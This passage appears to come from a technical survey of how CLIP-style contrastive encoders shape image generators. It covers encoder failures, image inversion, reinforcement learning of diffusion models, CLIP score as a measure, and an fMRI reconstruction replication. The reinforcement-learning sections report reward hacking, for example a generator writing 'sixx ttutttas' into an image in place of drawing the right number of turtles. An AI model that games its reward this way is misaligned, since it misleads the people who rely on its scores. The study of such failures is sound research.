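$$\sum_i a_i v_i,\qquad a_i=\frac{e^{q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}$$

The weights $a_i$ determine how much each word influences that part of the picture. For "a red cube on a blue cube", "red" and the first "cube" should have the most weight in the area of the upper cube. If the vectors for the two "cube" words don't indicate which colour belongs to which cube, the cubes can easily be drawn in the wrong colours.

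This arrangement avoids the mismatch in DALL-E 2's experiment because the generator receives text vectors both in training and in use. But CLIP's contrastive loss compares images only with a sentence's final embedding, so it shapes the individual token vectors only through their contribution to that embedding. If CLIP can match captions to images without learning who is chasing whom, its training does not require the token vectors to represent that information.

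Both systems also use a technique called classifier-free guidance. At each step, the generator estimates the noise once with the prompt ($\epsilon_c$) and once without it ($\epsilon_0$), and then exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_0+g\,(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_0)$$

A typical value of $g$ for Stable Diffusion is 7. Guidance makes pictures follow the prompt more closely and magnifies small differences between two prompts, but it can't restore a distinction that the vectors don't contain.

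### Different sentences with nearly the same embedding

If two sentences with different meanings have the same embedding, a generator that uses only the embedding must get at least one of them wrong. Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, turned this idea into an automatic search called MultiMon:

1. A program compares all pairs of sentences in a large collection. It keeps the 150 pairs with the highest similarity in CLIP, provided that DistilRoBERTa, an encoder trained on text, gives them a similarity below 0.7.
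2. GPT-4 gets this list and describes the general types of error in it.
3. GPT-4 writes 82 new pairs for each type. A pair counts as a success for the search if its CLIP similarity is above 0.88.

The search found 14 types of error. The table shows seven of them, with an example of each and the share of new pairs above the threshold.

| Difference between the sentences | Example | Pairs above 0.88 |
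|---|---|---|
| Quantifier | a bowl with many / few apples | 98.7% |
| Time | a flower blooming / that will bloom in spring | 96.2% |
| Presence | a landscape with / without a river | 91.5% |
| Roles | a man teaching a woman / a woman teaching a man | 91.5% |
| Position | a cat on top of / underneath a car | 89.6% |
| Number | two / four children playing soccer | 72.0% |
| Attribute | a tall / short pine tree | 35.3% |

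For pairs that differ in a quantifier, the average cosine similarity was 0.95. Liang's team had measured an average of 0.51 between two arbitrary captions, though possibly with a different CLIP model. For words with several meanings, only 1.2% of the new pairs were above the threshold, so GPT-4's description of that type was nearly useless for finding new pairs. Without examples from the sentence collection, GPT-4 named only two of the 14 types, and on average 29.3% of its new pairs were above the threshold.

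The researchers then gave 100 of the pairs to image generators, choosing at random for each pair among Midjourney 5.1 and three versions of Stable Diffusion. Two of the researchers looked at each picture alongside both sentences and decided which sentence it showed, if either, without knowing which pairs came from MultiMon. They counted a pair as a failure if they matched at least one of its two pictures to the wrong sentence or to neither. 80% of MultiMon's pairs failed, compared with 20.5% of pairs from a control version that started from random sentence pairs.

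A pair fails if even one of its pictures is wrong, so an 80% failure rate for pairs means that between 40% and 80% of the pictures were wrong. The control shows that the generators could handle ordinary prompts, but it doesn't isolate the effect of CLIP, because its sentence pairs differed more in meaning. For example, "a woman painting a beautiful landscape" and "a beautiful landscape painting on a wall" call for quite different pictures, so even a flawed picture is easier to match to the right sentence.

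Failures also became more common as CLIP similarity rose, but this evidence has the same weakness. Stable Diffusion also depends on token vectors, not only on the sentence embeddings that MultiMon compared. The token vectors for "few" and "many" may differ even where the embeddings of the two sentences are nearly equal.

The strongest test is to give the same prompts to generators without CLIP, as Tong and colleagues did with 27 prompts from the paper's figures. The prompts failed 70.8% of the time on DeepFloyd, which uses T5, a language model trained only on text, and 69.3% of the time on DALL-E 3, which the researchers also describe as working without CLIP. The set is small, and the researchers had picked many of the prompts because they produced striking errors. Still, the results suggest that CLIP's embeddings are not the only cause, since generators without CLIP should otherwise have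 drawn most of the prompts correctly.

Some errors depend on the choice of encoder. Running MultiMon on T5 instead of CLIP revealed eight types of error. Two of these, confusing pronouns such as "he" and "they" and confusing times of day, didn't appear with CLIP. In the paper's examples, prompts that relied on these distinctions produced wrong images from DeepFloyd but not from Stable Diffusion XL.

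### Number words

Counting errors are among the easiest for users to notice. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can CLIP Count Stars*, prompted Stable Diffusion for five pandas, and it mostly drew seven. They examined nine of OpenAI's CLIP models to find out whether CLIP was responsible.

They first compared 25 number words, from zero to 100, with the words "fewer" and "more". Larger numbers didn't move steadily closer to "more" or further from "fewer", and "zero" was the closest to both. They then generated images with different numbers of circles. The embeddings of these images lay close together, and in most models their similarity to "fewer" and "more" hardly changed with the number of circles.

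The researchers conclude that CLIP doesn't understand quantity, but their word test is weak evidence for this. CLIP's loss never compares one text with another, so it doesn't require "hundred" to be close to "more". The same experiment showed that words for neighbouring numbers have similar embeddings, so the text encoder does represent something about size. The circles are better evidence, because a generator or classifier can't use a count that the embedding doesn't encode. A direct test would have compared the images with captions such as "five circles". The paper also gives only a handful of Stable Diffusion examples, too few to link the wrong number of pandas to the embeddings.

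### Nonsense words

DALL-E 2 seemed to respond to made-up words. Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, asked it for pictures containing writing, such as two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles. The writing was gibberish, as it usually was with DALL-E 2, and they used pieces of it as new prompts. "Vicootes" produced vegetables, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds. "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons" produced insects and other pests in about half the pictures, and mostly other animals in the rest. A prompt combining the last two phrases with "eating" sometimes produced birds eating insects.

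Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst, replied that DALL-E 2 had no secret language, or at least that nobody had found one. When he added "3D render" to the insect phrase, he got sea creatures instead of insects, HotHardware reported in *An Image Generation AI Created Its Own Secret Language*. Analytics India Magazine quoted his best guess, which was that the apparent language was due to chance.

Another reply, The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language*, offers several explanations. "Apoploe" resembles Apodidae, the Latin name of a family of birds. The text encoder splits unknown words into fragments, and some of these may also occur in real words. DALL-E 2 also has to produce an image for any string. None of these fully explains the images, since removing single letters changed them in specific ways.

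CLIP gives a string the same text embedding every time, so the prior starts from the same vector and tends to arrive at similar subjects, whether or not the string means anything. Consistent pictures alone are therefore unsurprising. Evidence is needed for the claim that writing in a picture of a topic, when used as a prompt, produces more pictures of that topic. Daras and Dimakis give a few examples and acknowledge that finding them took many attempts. In the example with the farmers, the writing produced birds, which fit the original prompt only if the farmers were talking about birds.

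The dispute lacked a control like the random dots in *SPOOK*. The researchers could have collected many gibberish strings by a fixed rule, used all of them as prompts, and asked people who didn't know where the pictures came from to match them with the original topics. Without this, we can't tell how often chance would produce an equally good story. Daras and Dimakis themselves suggest that CLIP's text encoder happens to place "Apoploe vesrreaitais" near the word "bird", which is a more modest claim than a vocabulary. This is plausible, because some random strings in Miller's experiment matched photographs better than the correct labels did.

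### Sound and protein generators

The same designs work with other kinds of data, such as sound. CLAP is a contrastive model for sounds and their descriptions. Haohe Liu and other researchers published AudioLDM, a sound generator, in 2023. They trained it to produce sound from CLAP's embeddings of recordings, but when generating from a text, it takes CLAP's embedding of the text instead. In DALL-E 2's experiment, a decoder trained on one kind of embedding and used with the other gave the worst results. AudioLDM still produces recognisable sounds, so a decoder can work despite this mismatch. Training this way also lets the generator learn from recordings that have no descriptions.

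ProteinDT, by Shengchao Liu and others, is closer to DALL-E 2. A contrastive model first learns to match protein sequences with written descriptions. A second network then predicts a protein embedding from a text embedding, and a decoder turns the predicted embedding into an amino acid sequence.

Generated proteins are harder to evaluate than generated images because nobody can see whether a sequence fits its description. The researchers took prompts from the dataset they had used for the contrastive model, then used that same model to judge whether the generated sequences matched. A good result shows that the decoder produces sequences that this model matches to the intended description, but not that the proteins would have the described function. Dotted canvases also match their labels according to the CLIP model that selected them, but nearly all fail with a different encoder. The prompts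 were also familiar to the model, so the test provides little evidence about descriptions of proteins unlike any known one. Laboratory measurements would be the best check, and a predictor trained independently on other data would be a cheaper one.

### Text encoders in current generators

The table shows the gradual move away from CLIP in some well-known open models.

| Generator | Text encoder |
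|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | CLIP |
| Stable Diffusion XL (2023) | CLIP |
| Stable Diffusion 3 (2024) | two CLIP encoders and T5 |
| FLUX.1 (2024) | CLIP and T5 |
| FLUX.2 (2025) | a language model (Mistral or Qwen) |

In FLUX.1, CLIP provides a single vector that summarises the prompt, while T5 provides one for each token. *oboro* (2025) reports that new generators are also adopting Gemma, a family of small language models from Google. Seedream combines features from a language model with features from a second model for the shapes of written characters, according to the survey of earlier work in *GRAN-TED* (2025). Companies often publish little about the encoders in their closed generators, so the trend among open generators may not hold for closed ones.

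Some new work still uses CLIP-type encoders, though. *Yuan-TecSwin* (2025) uses a multilingual CLIP encoder for Chinese prompts. It argues that CLIP and image generators both learn from captioned images, and that this shared kind of data matters more than a language model's command of complex text.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested how much the text encoder matters in *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation*. They trained 27 generators with Stable Diffusion 2's design on the same 46 million pictures, changing only the text encoder and how they extracted its vectors. GPT-4o then scored from 0 to 1 how well the pictures matched 1,600 difficult prompts. The best encoder was bge-Gemma2, a language model already fine-tuned to produce embeddings.

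| Type of prompt | CLIP | T5 | bge-Gemma2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 0.622 | 0.741 | 0.789 |
| Scenes | 0.731 | 0.809 | 0.846 |
| Attributes | 0.612 | 0.737 | 0.787 |
| Counting | 0.529 | 0.677 | 0.745 |
| Negation | 0.480 | 0.599 | 0.712 |
| Telling similar objects apart | 0.425 | 0.675 | 0.744 |

CLIP came closest to the others on scenes and fell furthest behind on prompts that require telling objects apart. This would be expected if its vectors contain the subjects of a prompt but few of the relations between them. However, the encoders also differ in size, from 354 million parameters for CLIP's to 4.7 billion for T5's and about 9 billion for bge-Gemma2. CLIP also accepts only 77 tokens, and a language model had expanded the prompts before the test, so CLIP may have lost the end of many of them.

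Size alone isn't enough either, since another fine-tuned language model with 7 billion parameters scored only 0.482, well below CLIP. The method of extracting the vectors mattered about as much as the choice of language model. The table's scores for bge-Gemma2 come from averaging the outputs of all its layers. With the last layer alone, it scored 0.737, slightly below T5. Developers usually train embedding models like bge-Gemma2 with a contrastive loss on pairs of texts, so the contrastive loss is probably not what limits CLIP. Its training captions and small size are more likely causes.

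### Generators that work out the grammar themselves

A better encoder helps only if the generator uses the information it provides. Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* by removing the context from the token vectors. For the word "red" in second position, for example, they averaged the vectors that the encoder produced for "red" in the same position across unrelated sentences. The average still represents the word and its position, but not what is red in the actual prompt.

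Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and a small version of FLUX.2 generated pictures from these averaged vectors and from the normal ones. A language model that can judge images then compared the two sets. In most settings, it rated the pictures from averaged vectors as equal or better at least 65% of the time. It rated the normal pictures as equal or better 70% to 90% of the time, so the loss of context made the pictures moderately worse. The generators could even distinguish "a white box on a black box" from "a black box on a white box", so they must have used the word order to match each colour to its box.

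An encoder that fails to link colours to objects should do less harm in such generators. But the share of equal or better pictures dropped to between 41.5% and 57.0% on prompts averaging about 400 words, and it was between 24% and 37% on prompts that asked for written text in the picture.

Older generators failed almost completely with the averaged vectors. The share was 0.2% for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 4% for Stable Diffusion XL. Spingarn and colleagues infer that these models depend on the text encoder to interpret the sentence. Newer generators process the picture with a transformer, while older ones use another type of network, a U-Net. With the same T5 encoder, a transformer reached 67.6% and a U-Net 26.3%, so the type of generator also matters.

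The older models may have failed because they work badly on unfamiliar vectors, rather than because they need the context. No encoder produced the averages over many sentences, so these vectors were unfamiliar to the generators, as text embeddings were to DALL-E 2's decoder when it received them in place of image embeddings. Researchers could test this by training a U-Net on averaged vectors from the start. If it still mixed up colours, that would show that it depends on the encoder for the grammar.

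Generators that encode prompts with a language model instead of CLIP still give objects the wrong attributes, such as colours, but rewording the prompt does more to correct these errors. *CCG Diffusion* (2026) describes a method for correcting them in both Stable Diffusion, which uses CLIP, and Sana, which uses the language model Gemma. One part of the method corrects which words influence which areas of the picture, and tends to help Stable Diffusion more. Another part adds instructions about position to the prompt. For colours, it improves Stable Diffusion only about a third as much as Sana, possibly because CLIP can't represent the added instructions well.

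## Generators and images optimised to raise a match score

A program can also start from an image, compute its match score with a caption, change the image to raise the score, and repeat this thousands of times. Unlike a conditioned generator, which has learned from real pictures what usually goes with an embedding, this process has nothing to keep its images close to real pictures. It moves towards the images with the highest scores, including those whose scores are wrong.

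In a simple model, an image's score is the sum of how well it really matches and an error. Suppose that both vary independently, and roughly normally, over the images that the search can reach, with variances $\sigma_m^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$. If the search finds an image whose score is $g$ above the average, the part of $g$ that comes from error is on average

$$g\cdot\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_m^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

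Choosing whichever of two finished pictures has the higher match score raises the score only slightly, so it adds little error. Optimising the pixels over thousands of steps raises the score much more, and it also produces images unlike any in the training data, where the score's errors are probably larger.

### Recognisable pictures from pixels

The searches for fooling images ended in noise or dots because nothing in them favoured recognisable pictures. Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, also started from random pixels but added constraints. This procedure is called inversion, because it goes from an embedding back to an image. It maximises

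$$s(A(x),c)-\alpha\,\mathrm{TV}(x)-\beta\lVert x\rVert_1$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity between the image $x$ and the prompt $c$, and $A$ is a random alteration. The constraints work as follows:

- At each step, the program scores several altered copies of the image, which it has rotated, shifted, rescaled and recoloured at random, sometimes with added noise. A pattern that works only at exact pixel positions gains little from this.
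- The total variation, TV, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so subtracting it favours smooth images. The last term penalises large pixel values.
- The search begins with 64 × 64 pixels and moves to 128 × 128 after 900 steps and to 224 × 224 after 1,800. It ends after 3,400 steps.

The results are recognisable pictures. The prompt "Panda mad scientist mixing sparkling chemicals" produced an image of that scene, and a picture for "a person jumping in a park" showed a blurred person jumping.

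*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) expresses the image as a sum of layers at every resolution from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224 and optimises all the layers together. In the paper's example, optimising the pixels directly produced noise. Using randomly altered copies of the image and three CLIP models instead of one added some structure, but the picture became coherent only with the layers.

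The layers can still produce any image, because the finest one can represent every pixel. They probably work by changing which patterns grow fastest. One value in the 4 × 4 layer controls a square of 56 × 56 pixels, and its gradient is the sum of the gradients of all 3,136. If brightening the whole square would raise the score, these gradients reinforce each other and the square changes quickly. If a fine pattern of light and dark dots would raise the score, they mostly cancel. Fort and Whitaker say that they have no complete theory of why the method works.

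These pictures are evidence that CLIP's high scores depend at least partly on what objects look like. Smoothness and random shifts contain no information about the appearance of a panda or a volcano, so the shapes must come from the encoder. If the scores depended only on meaningless pixel patterns, optimising under these constraints should produce smooth nonsense. Most images with a given embedding may still be unrecognisable, but some are recognisable, and a mild preference for coarse shapes is enough to find them.

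This doesn't make the method reliable. Fort and Whitaker found that some CLIP models were particularly bad at producing pictures, for no obvious reason. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) uses Fort and Whitaker's layers because patterns found by an unconstrained search transfer poorly to other models, as the dotted canvases did.

### What the pictures contain

Some errors in the inverted pictures match known weaknesses of CLIP. Fort and Whitaker had to subtract a fraction of the image's score for the phrase "Optical Character Recognition", because otherwise the prompt's words tended to appear in the picture. CLIP has learned to recognise written text, so writing the caption into an image easily raises its score. They also subtracted the score for "multiple exposure" to avoid overlapping images. For "a big dog chasing a small kitten", Kazemi's team got a big kitten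 chasing a small dog, apparently because the score depends more on the words in the prompt than on the relations between them.

Other results may reflect the training data. Of 100 pictures made for the prompt "a successful student in university", a second CLIP model classified 98 as showing a man. For "a nurse in the pediatric ward", it classified all 100 as showing a woman. The second model may share the first one's associations, but when the prompt named a gender, its labels matched almost perfectly.

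Some harmless prompts, including "a beautiful landscape", produced pictures that an automatic filter flagged as sexually explicit. The words closest to the prompt's embedding were all harmless, such as "scenic" and "mountains", while those closest to the picture's embedding included obscenities. Kazemi and colleagues infer that CLIP's training data contained a lot of explicit material. A comparison between models also suggests that the training data matters. For one actress's name, the filter flagged 94 of 100 pictures from OpenAI's model and 43 from a model trained on LAION-2B.

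The lists of nearest words are weaker evidence. The lists for four celebrities all include "yea", "oh" and "eh", which don't describe any of them. These words and some of the obscenities may be hubs.

### Higher scores and worse pictures

D’Orazio, Briglia and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder*, measured the conflict between match score and realism. They represent the image as a small neural network that takes a position and returns its colour, and they optimise the network's weights instead of the pixels. The method has four main parts:

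1. The search starts from a network that reproduces a blurred photograph whose caption resembles the prompt. Special training makes this network stable when its weights change slightly.
2. A schedule adjusts the layers for coarse shapes before those for fine detail.
3. A rotation, fitted to the 256 nearest caption-image pairs, moves the prompt's embedding across the modality gap into the region of image embeddings.
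4. An extra term in the loss keeps the picture's embedding close to those of similar real photographs.

The researchers removed these parts and generated pictures for 1,000 captions. A lower Fréchet inception distance (FID) means more realistic pictures, and the match score is the cosine similarity multiplied by 100.

| Version | FID | Match score |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 107.1 | 38.8 |
| Without the coarse-to-fine schedule | 185.1 | 30.5 |
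| Without the stable starting network | 121.0 | 43.0 |
| Without the rotation | 111.3 | 46.4 |
| Without the link to real photographs | 119.7 | 49.5 |

In the last three rows, the score rose while realism fell. Without the rotation, the pictures became cluttered and sometimes had duplicated elements. Without the link to real photographs, colours became harsher and small objects appeared twice. The paper's labels imply that the last two versions also lacked the schedule, but its discussion implies that they kept it, so these rows may not show the effect of removing only one part.

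The method uses real photographs, so its pictures don't come from CLIP alone. But a version without the starting photograph, the rotation and the extra loss term still had a better FID than Fort and Whitaker's method. Even when a search for a bowl of oranges began with a picture of a lake, the result showed oranges, and the lake mainly affected the layout and colours.

### Retraining CLIP for better gradients

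Another remedy is to change the scorer, as Roy Ganz and Michael Elad did in 2023 with CLIPAG, a version of CLIP with adversarial fine-tuning. In this training, a program looks for small changes to an image that spoil its match, and the model learns to score the changed image correctly. Afterwards, only visible changes affect the score much, so following the gradient tends to draw parts of objects instead of noise.

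Their later CLIP-JEM treats generation as minimising an energy, a number that should be low for a real image with a fitting caption and high for everything else. This addresses a gap in the contrastive loss, which never compares a real image with an unrealistic one that has the same caption. D'Orazio's team lists these results for captions from MS-COCO:

| Method | CLIP retrained | FID | Match score |
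|---|---|---|---|
| Kazemi's inversion | no | 140.1 | 61.4 |
| Fort and Whitaker, one CLIP model | no | 161.8 | 22.7 |
| Fort and Whitaker, three CLIP models | no | 121.6 | 36.9 |
| D'Orazio's implicit inversion | no | 72.5 | 38.6 |
| CLIPAG | yes | 42.3 | 34.7 |
| CLIP-JEM, same size | yes | 68.3 | 34.5 |
| CLIP-JEM, much larger | yes | 23.4 | 33.5 |

CLIPAG's pictures are clearly more realistic than those from any unmodified CLIP model. The energy approach did no better at the same size, so the larger network probably accounts for much of the 23.4. GLIDE, an ordinary generator, reached 12.2. One of the least realistic methods has the highest match score in the table. True pairs usually have a cosine of about 0.3, so an average of 0.61 is a sign of overfitting to the score.

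### Guiding a generator from outside

A program can optimise the vector $z$ from which a generator $G$ makes a picture, instead of optimising the pixels directly. Each step moves $z$ in the direction that raises the match score $s(G(z),c)$. Soon after CLIP's release, open-source developers used this method with generators called GANs. The best-known system was VQGAN-CLIP. According to Fort and Whitaker, its early users quickly found that scoring randomly altered copies of each picture stabilised the search.

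The generator limits the search to pictures it can make, which excludes most static but doesn't make the scores trustworthy. Freiberger's team found one of its fooling images for ten artwork titles by searching only the outputs of Stable Diffusion's image decoder. A generator can also make pictures of written words and duplicated objects, so limiting the search this way wouldn't prevent these artefacts.

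Diffusion models add another difficulty because the scorer would have to rate noisy, half-finished pictures of a kind absent from its training data. The universal guidance method avoids this by scoring the finished picture that the generator predicts at each step.

In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) tested universal guidance with the LAION aesthetics predictor, which estimates people's ratings of images from their CLIP embeddings. For 50 pictures of a wolf, guidance raised the average predicted rating from 5.95 to 6.14, but took almost two minutes per picture, compared with four seconds for ordinary generation. Changing the generator's weights raised the rating to 6.63.

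### Changing a generator's weights

Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself, so that later pictures score higher without any further search. Black's team treats each denoising step as a decision and gives a reward $r$ only for the finished picture $x_0$. With $\theta$ for the generator's weights, the direction of the update is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[r(x_0,c)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\Big]$$

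The program first subtracts the prompt's average reward from each picture's reward, so the update makes the steps that produced above-average pictures more likely and those that produced below-average pictures less likely. The update needs only the value of the reward, so any program can be the scorer.

With the aesthetics predictor as the reward, the generator went from producing natural-looking animals to artistic drawings. The highest-rated images in the predictor's training data were mostly artworks, so this change reflects those ratings as well as any weakness of CLIP.

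In the best-known failure, when prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write the number into the picture instead of drawing that many. One image had "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles. This is reward hacking, which means raising a reward without improving what it was meant to measure.

In this case, LLaVA, a language model that accepts images, described the picture, and a second program, BERTScore, compared the description with the prompt. The result was not a CLIP match score. LLaVA uses a CLIP encoder, which may have made the writing easy to detect, but any scorer that can recognise text in images could make the same mistake. The case therefore shows that optimisation can produce misleading text without an attacker, but it isn't evidence about contrastive scores in particular.

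The same kind of reward also produced real improvements. The original generator never succeeded with "a dolphin riding a bike", but it learned to draw such scenes after training on many prompts at once. Black and colleagues avoided the worst hacking by looking at the pictures and choosing the last version before they deteriorated, but had no general way to prevent hacking. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) proposes training methods for this problem and tests them on the aesthetics predictor and on PickScore and HPSv2, two CLIP models fine-tuned on people's preferences.

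### A systematic study of reward hacking

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the image generator Janus-Pro with different rewards and tracked eight measures of quality. They used three scorers:

- HPS, a CLIP model fine-tuned to predict which images people prefer
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present
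- ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt

Each reward mostly improved the measures closest to it. Training on HPS raised the aesthetic ratings but lowered the scores for correct objects and arrangement, and after about 1,200 steps the measures collapsed. Training on the detector or ORM raised the scores for objects and arrangement but lowered those for aesthetics and human preference. A fourth setting, which combined HPS with the detector, gave steadier, more moderate gains.

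The pictures showed similar biases. HPS led to oversaturated colours, even when the detector was added. The detector and ORM led to simple scenes centred on one object. All four settings also produced distortions, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

To test whether the scorers penalise such artefacts, the team collected 202 pairs of generated images. Both images in a pair had the same prompt, but only one had visible artefacts. The table shows how often each scorer gave the clean image the higher score. Accuracy counts a tie as half correct.

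| Scorer | Accuracy | Right | Tie | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArtifactReward | 80% | 161 | 2 | 39 |
| ImageReward | 68% | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| UnifiedReward | 65% | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| Grounding DINO | 58% | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 56% | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| HPS | 53% | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| DeQA | 51% | 104 | 0 | 98 |
| LAION aesthetics predictor | 42% | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| MANIQA | 40% | 80 | 0 | 122 |

The low accuracies have different causes. HPS always scored one image higher, but its choices were little better than chance, and the aesthetics predictor more often scored the damaged image higher. Grounding DINO and ORM usually gave both images the same score, but when their scores differed, they were right about three quarters of the time. Optimising for such a scorer wouldn't favour artefacts directly, but most artefacts wouldn't lower the score.

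ArtifactReward is the team's own detector. It prompts Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that accepts images, to answer whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts. The reward is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". A program improved the wording of the prompt using about 200 labelled images. The comparison favours ArtifactReward somewhat, because none of the other scorers was built for this task.

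The team then added ArtifactReward to each training reward. GPT-4o rated pictures from the larger version of Janus-Pro, with seven billion parameters, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Training reward | Match with prompt | Aesthetics | Realism | Realism with ArtifactReward added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 | – |
| HPS | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
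| ORM | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

Training on HPS improved aesthetics but worsened realism, the expected pattern of reward hacking. Even without ArtifactReward, ORM and the combined reward improved all three ratings, and every reward did so with the one-billion-parameter version. Hong and colleagues describe artefacts as a universal failure of current rewards, but their ratings suggest the narrower conclusion that training on these rewards fails to remove artefacts but can still make a weak generator better overall.

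Adding ArtifactReward raised realism in every setting but usually lowered aesthetics somewhat. Longer or stronger optimisation might exploit this detector too, since the detector still selected the damaged image in 39 pairs.

### Contrastive scorers compared with others

Reward hacking doesn't require a contrastive model, or even a learned one. When Black and colleagues rewarded pictures for being hard to compress, the generator eventually produced only noise. The file size was measured correctly, but a large file wasn't all the user wanted. Distorted objects also appeared when a detector and a language model scored the images. MANIQA, a network that rates image quality, did worst on the artefact test.

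Other failures are more closely linked to contrastive training. The reversed dog and kitten are consistent with CLIP's weakness with relations. The clutter in pictures made without the rotation fits the modality gap, since optimising an image directly towards a text embedding moves it away from the region of real photographs. A plain match score also does little to keep images realistic, because the loss trained CLIP to choose between captions for real images, not to distinguish real images from damaged ones.

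HPS isn't a clean test of this because its oversaturated colours could come from the preferences it learned later. Hong's team didn't train on the plain CLIP score, although the recent training methods DanceGRPO and AR-GRPO use it alongside HPS. A direct comparison would require training the same generator separately on plain CLIP, HPS and a language model's judgement, for the same number of steps.

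### CLIP score as an evaluation measure

Researchers also compare generators by the average match score between their pictures and the prompts. This measure, called CLIP score or CLIPSIM, needs no human ratings or reference pictures. It can reveal large failures, such as pictures of the wrong subject. But CLIP is weak at relations, counting and negation, so two generators can have similar scores even when only one follows those parts of a prompt.

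The match score becomes misleading when the method under test has optimised it. D'Orazio's inverted pictures score 38.6. *Shortcutting Pre-trained Flow Matching Diffusion Models is Almost Free Lunch* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports 34.97 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a modern generator with a much better FID. The higher score does not show that inversion makes better pictures, though the two studies may also have used different CLIP models and captions.

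Cai and colleagues use the match score more safely, to check how much worse a generator's images get when it makes them in three or four steps instead of 32. They don't train on the score, and they also report FID. When one CLIP model has been used for optimisation, a second would be a better check, but it may share many of the first model's errors.

Evaluations increasingly use multimodal language models. VQAScore is the probability that such a model answers "Yes" when asked whether an image shows what the prompt describes. The WISE benchmark uses GPT-4o to give each image separate ratings for its match with the prompt, realism and aesthetics. These models can take word order into account, which a single embedding often can't.

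These scorers are also more useful when they played no part in the training. In Hong's experiments, ORM's scores rose steadily when ORM was the reward, but VQAScore, which measures much the same thing with another model, showed no consistent rise. Anyone evaluating with ORM alone would have seen an improvement that didn't consistently appear in VQAScore. Language models also have weaknesses, though. UnifiedReward, which also uses one, gave the same score to clean and damaged images in 92 of the 202 pairs, and LLaVA accepted a misspelled number in place of the right number of turtles.

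## Pictures reconstructed from brain activity: a replication study

Neuroscientists also use CLIP features to guide image generators, but they predict the features from brain scans instead of computing them from captions. They aim to reconstruct what a person was looking at during the scan. In 2023, two teams published reconstructions that looked realistic and often showed the right subject. A later replication found that much of this success depended on the test images being similar to the training images.

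### From scan to picture

The scans come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. A scan gives one number for each of thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels. Ozcelik and VanRullen (2023), in *Natural scene reconstruction from fMRI signals using generative latent diffusion*, describe Brain-Diffuser, a system that turns these numbers into a picture:

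1. A regression predicts, from the voxels, the code that an image-compression network would give the picture. The network decodes this into a rough first guess of 64 × 64 pixels.
2. Two more regressions predict CLIP features, one for the picture and one for its captions.
3. A diffusion model adds noise to the first guess and removes it again in 37 steps, with the predicted CLIP features as conditioning.

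Ozcelik and VanRullen trained only the regressions and used the other networks unchanged. The CLIP features include more than the final embedding. There are 257 vectors for the picture, most of them for single patches, and 77 for the words of the caption.

Yu Takagi and Shinji Nishimoto published a similar system in the same year. It uses Stable Diffusion and predicts CLIP features for the captions but not for the picture.

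Both teams used the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), for which eight people each viewed thousands of photographs from MS COCO. For each of four participants, Ozcelik and VanRullen trained their system on 8,859 photographs and tested it on 982 others. They reported that the reconstructions kept most of each photograph's layout and subject matter and were better than those of earlier methods. For one photograph, the system generated a right-facing airliner on a runway under a blue sky from every participant's scans.

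### The second dataset

Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024; journal version 2025) reran both systems with the published code in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*. On NSD, they reproduced Brain-Diffuser's results. Takagi and Nishimoto's system did slightly worse than in the original paper but still got the subjects of the images right.

The researchers then trained and tested both systems on Deeprecon, a dataset designed to keep training and test images apart. Deeprecon had no captions, so they paid online workers to write five for each training image.

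| | NSD | Deeprecon |
|---|---|---|
| Training images per participant | 8,859 | 1,200 |
| Brain samples per participant | about 30,000 | about 8,000 |
| Test images | 982 photographs | 50 photographs and 40 artificial shapes |
| Test subjects also in training | mostly | no |

On Deeprecon, the pictures from both systems still looked realistic but matched the test images much less closely. Even when the participant had seen a plain geometric shape, the systems produced realistic pictures that looked nothing like it.

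An older method, iCNN (2019), gave faithful results on both datasets. It predicts the intermediate outputs of VGG19, an image classifier, and then adjusts a picture until VGG19's outputs for it match the predictions.

The laboratory that did the replication had also developed iCNN and Deeprecon. This comparison relies on example pictures instead of a score. Deeprecon has far fewer training images, so the new categories may not be the only reason for the failure. But iCNN had the same disadvantage, so the scans must contain enough information for at least one method to work.

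### Pictures from shuffled scans

Takagi and Nishimoto had generated five pictures for each test image and presented the one most similar to the image the person had seen. To find out how much this selection could achieve on its own, Shirakawa's team shuffled each voxel's values separately across all the NSD test images. Every voxel kept its usual range of values, but the combined scan no longer had anything to do with the picture. When the team generated five pictures from such scans and chose the best, they still got convincing matches.

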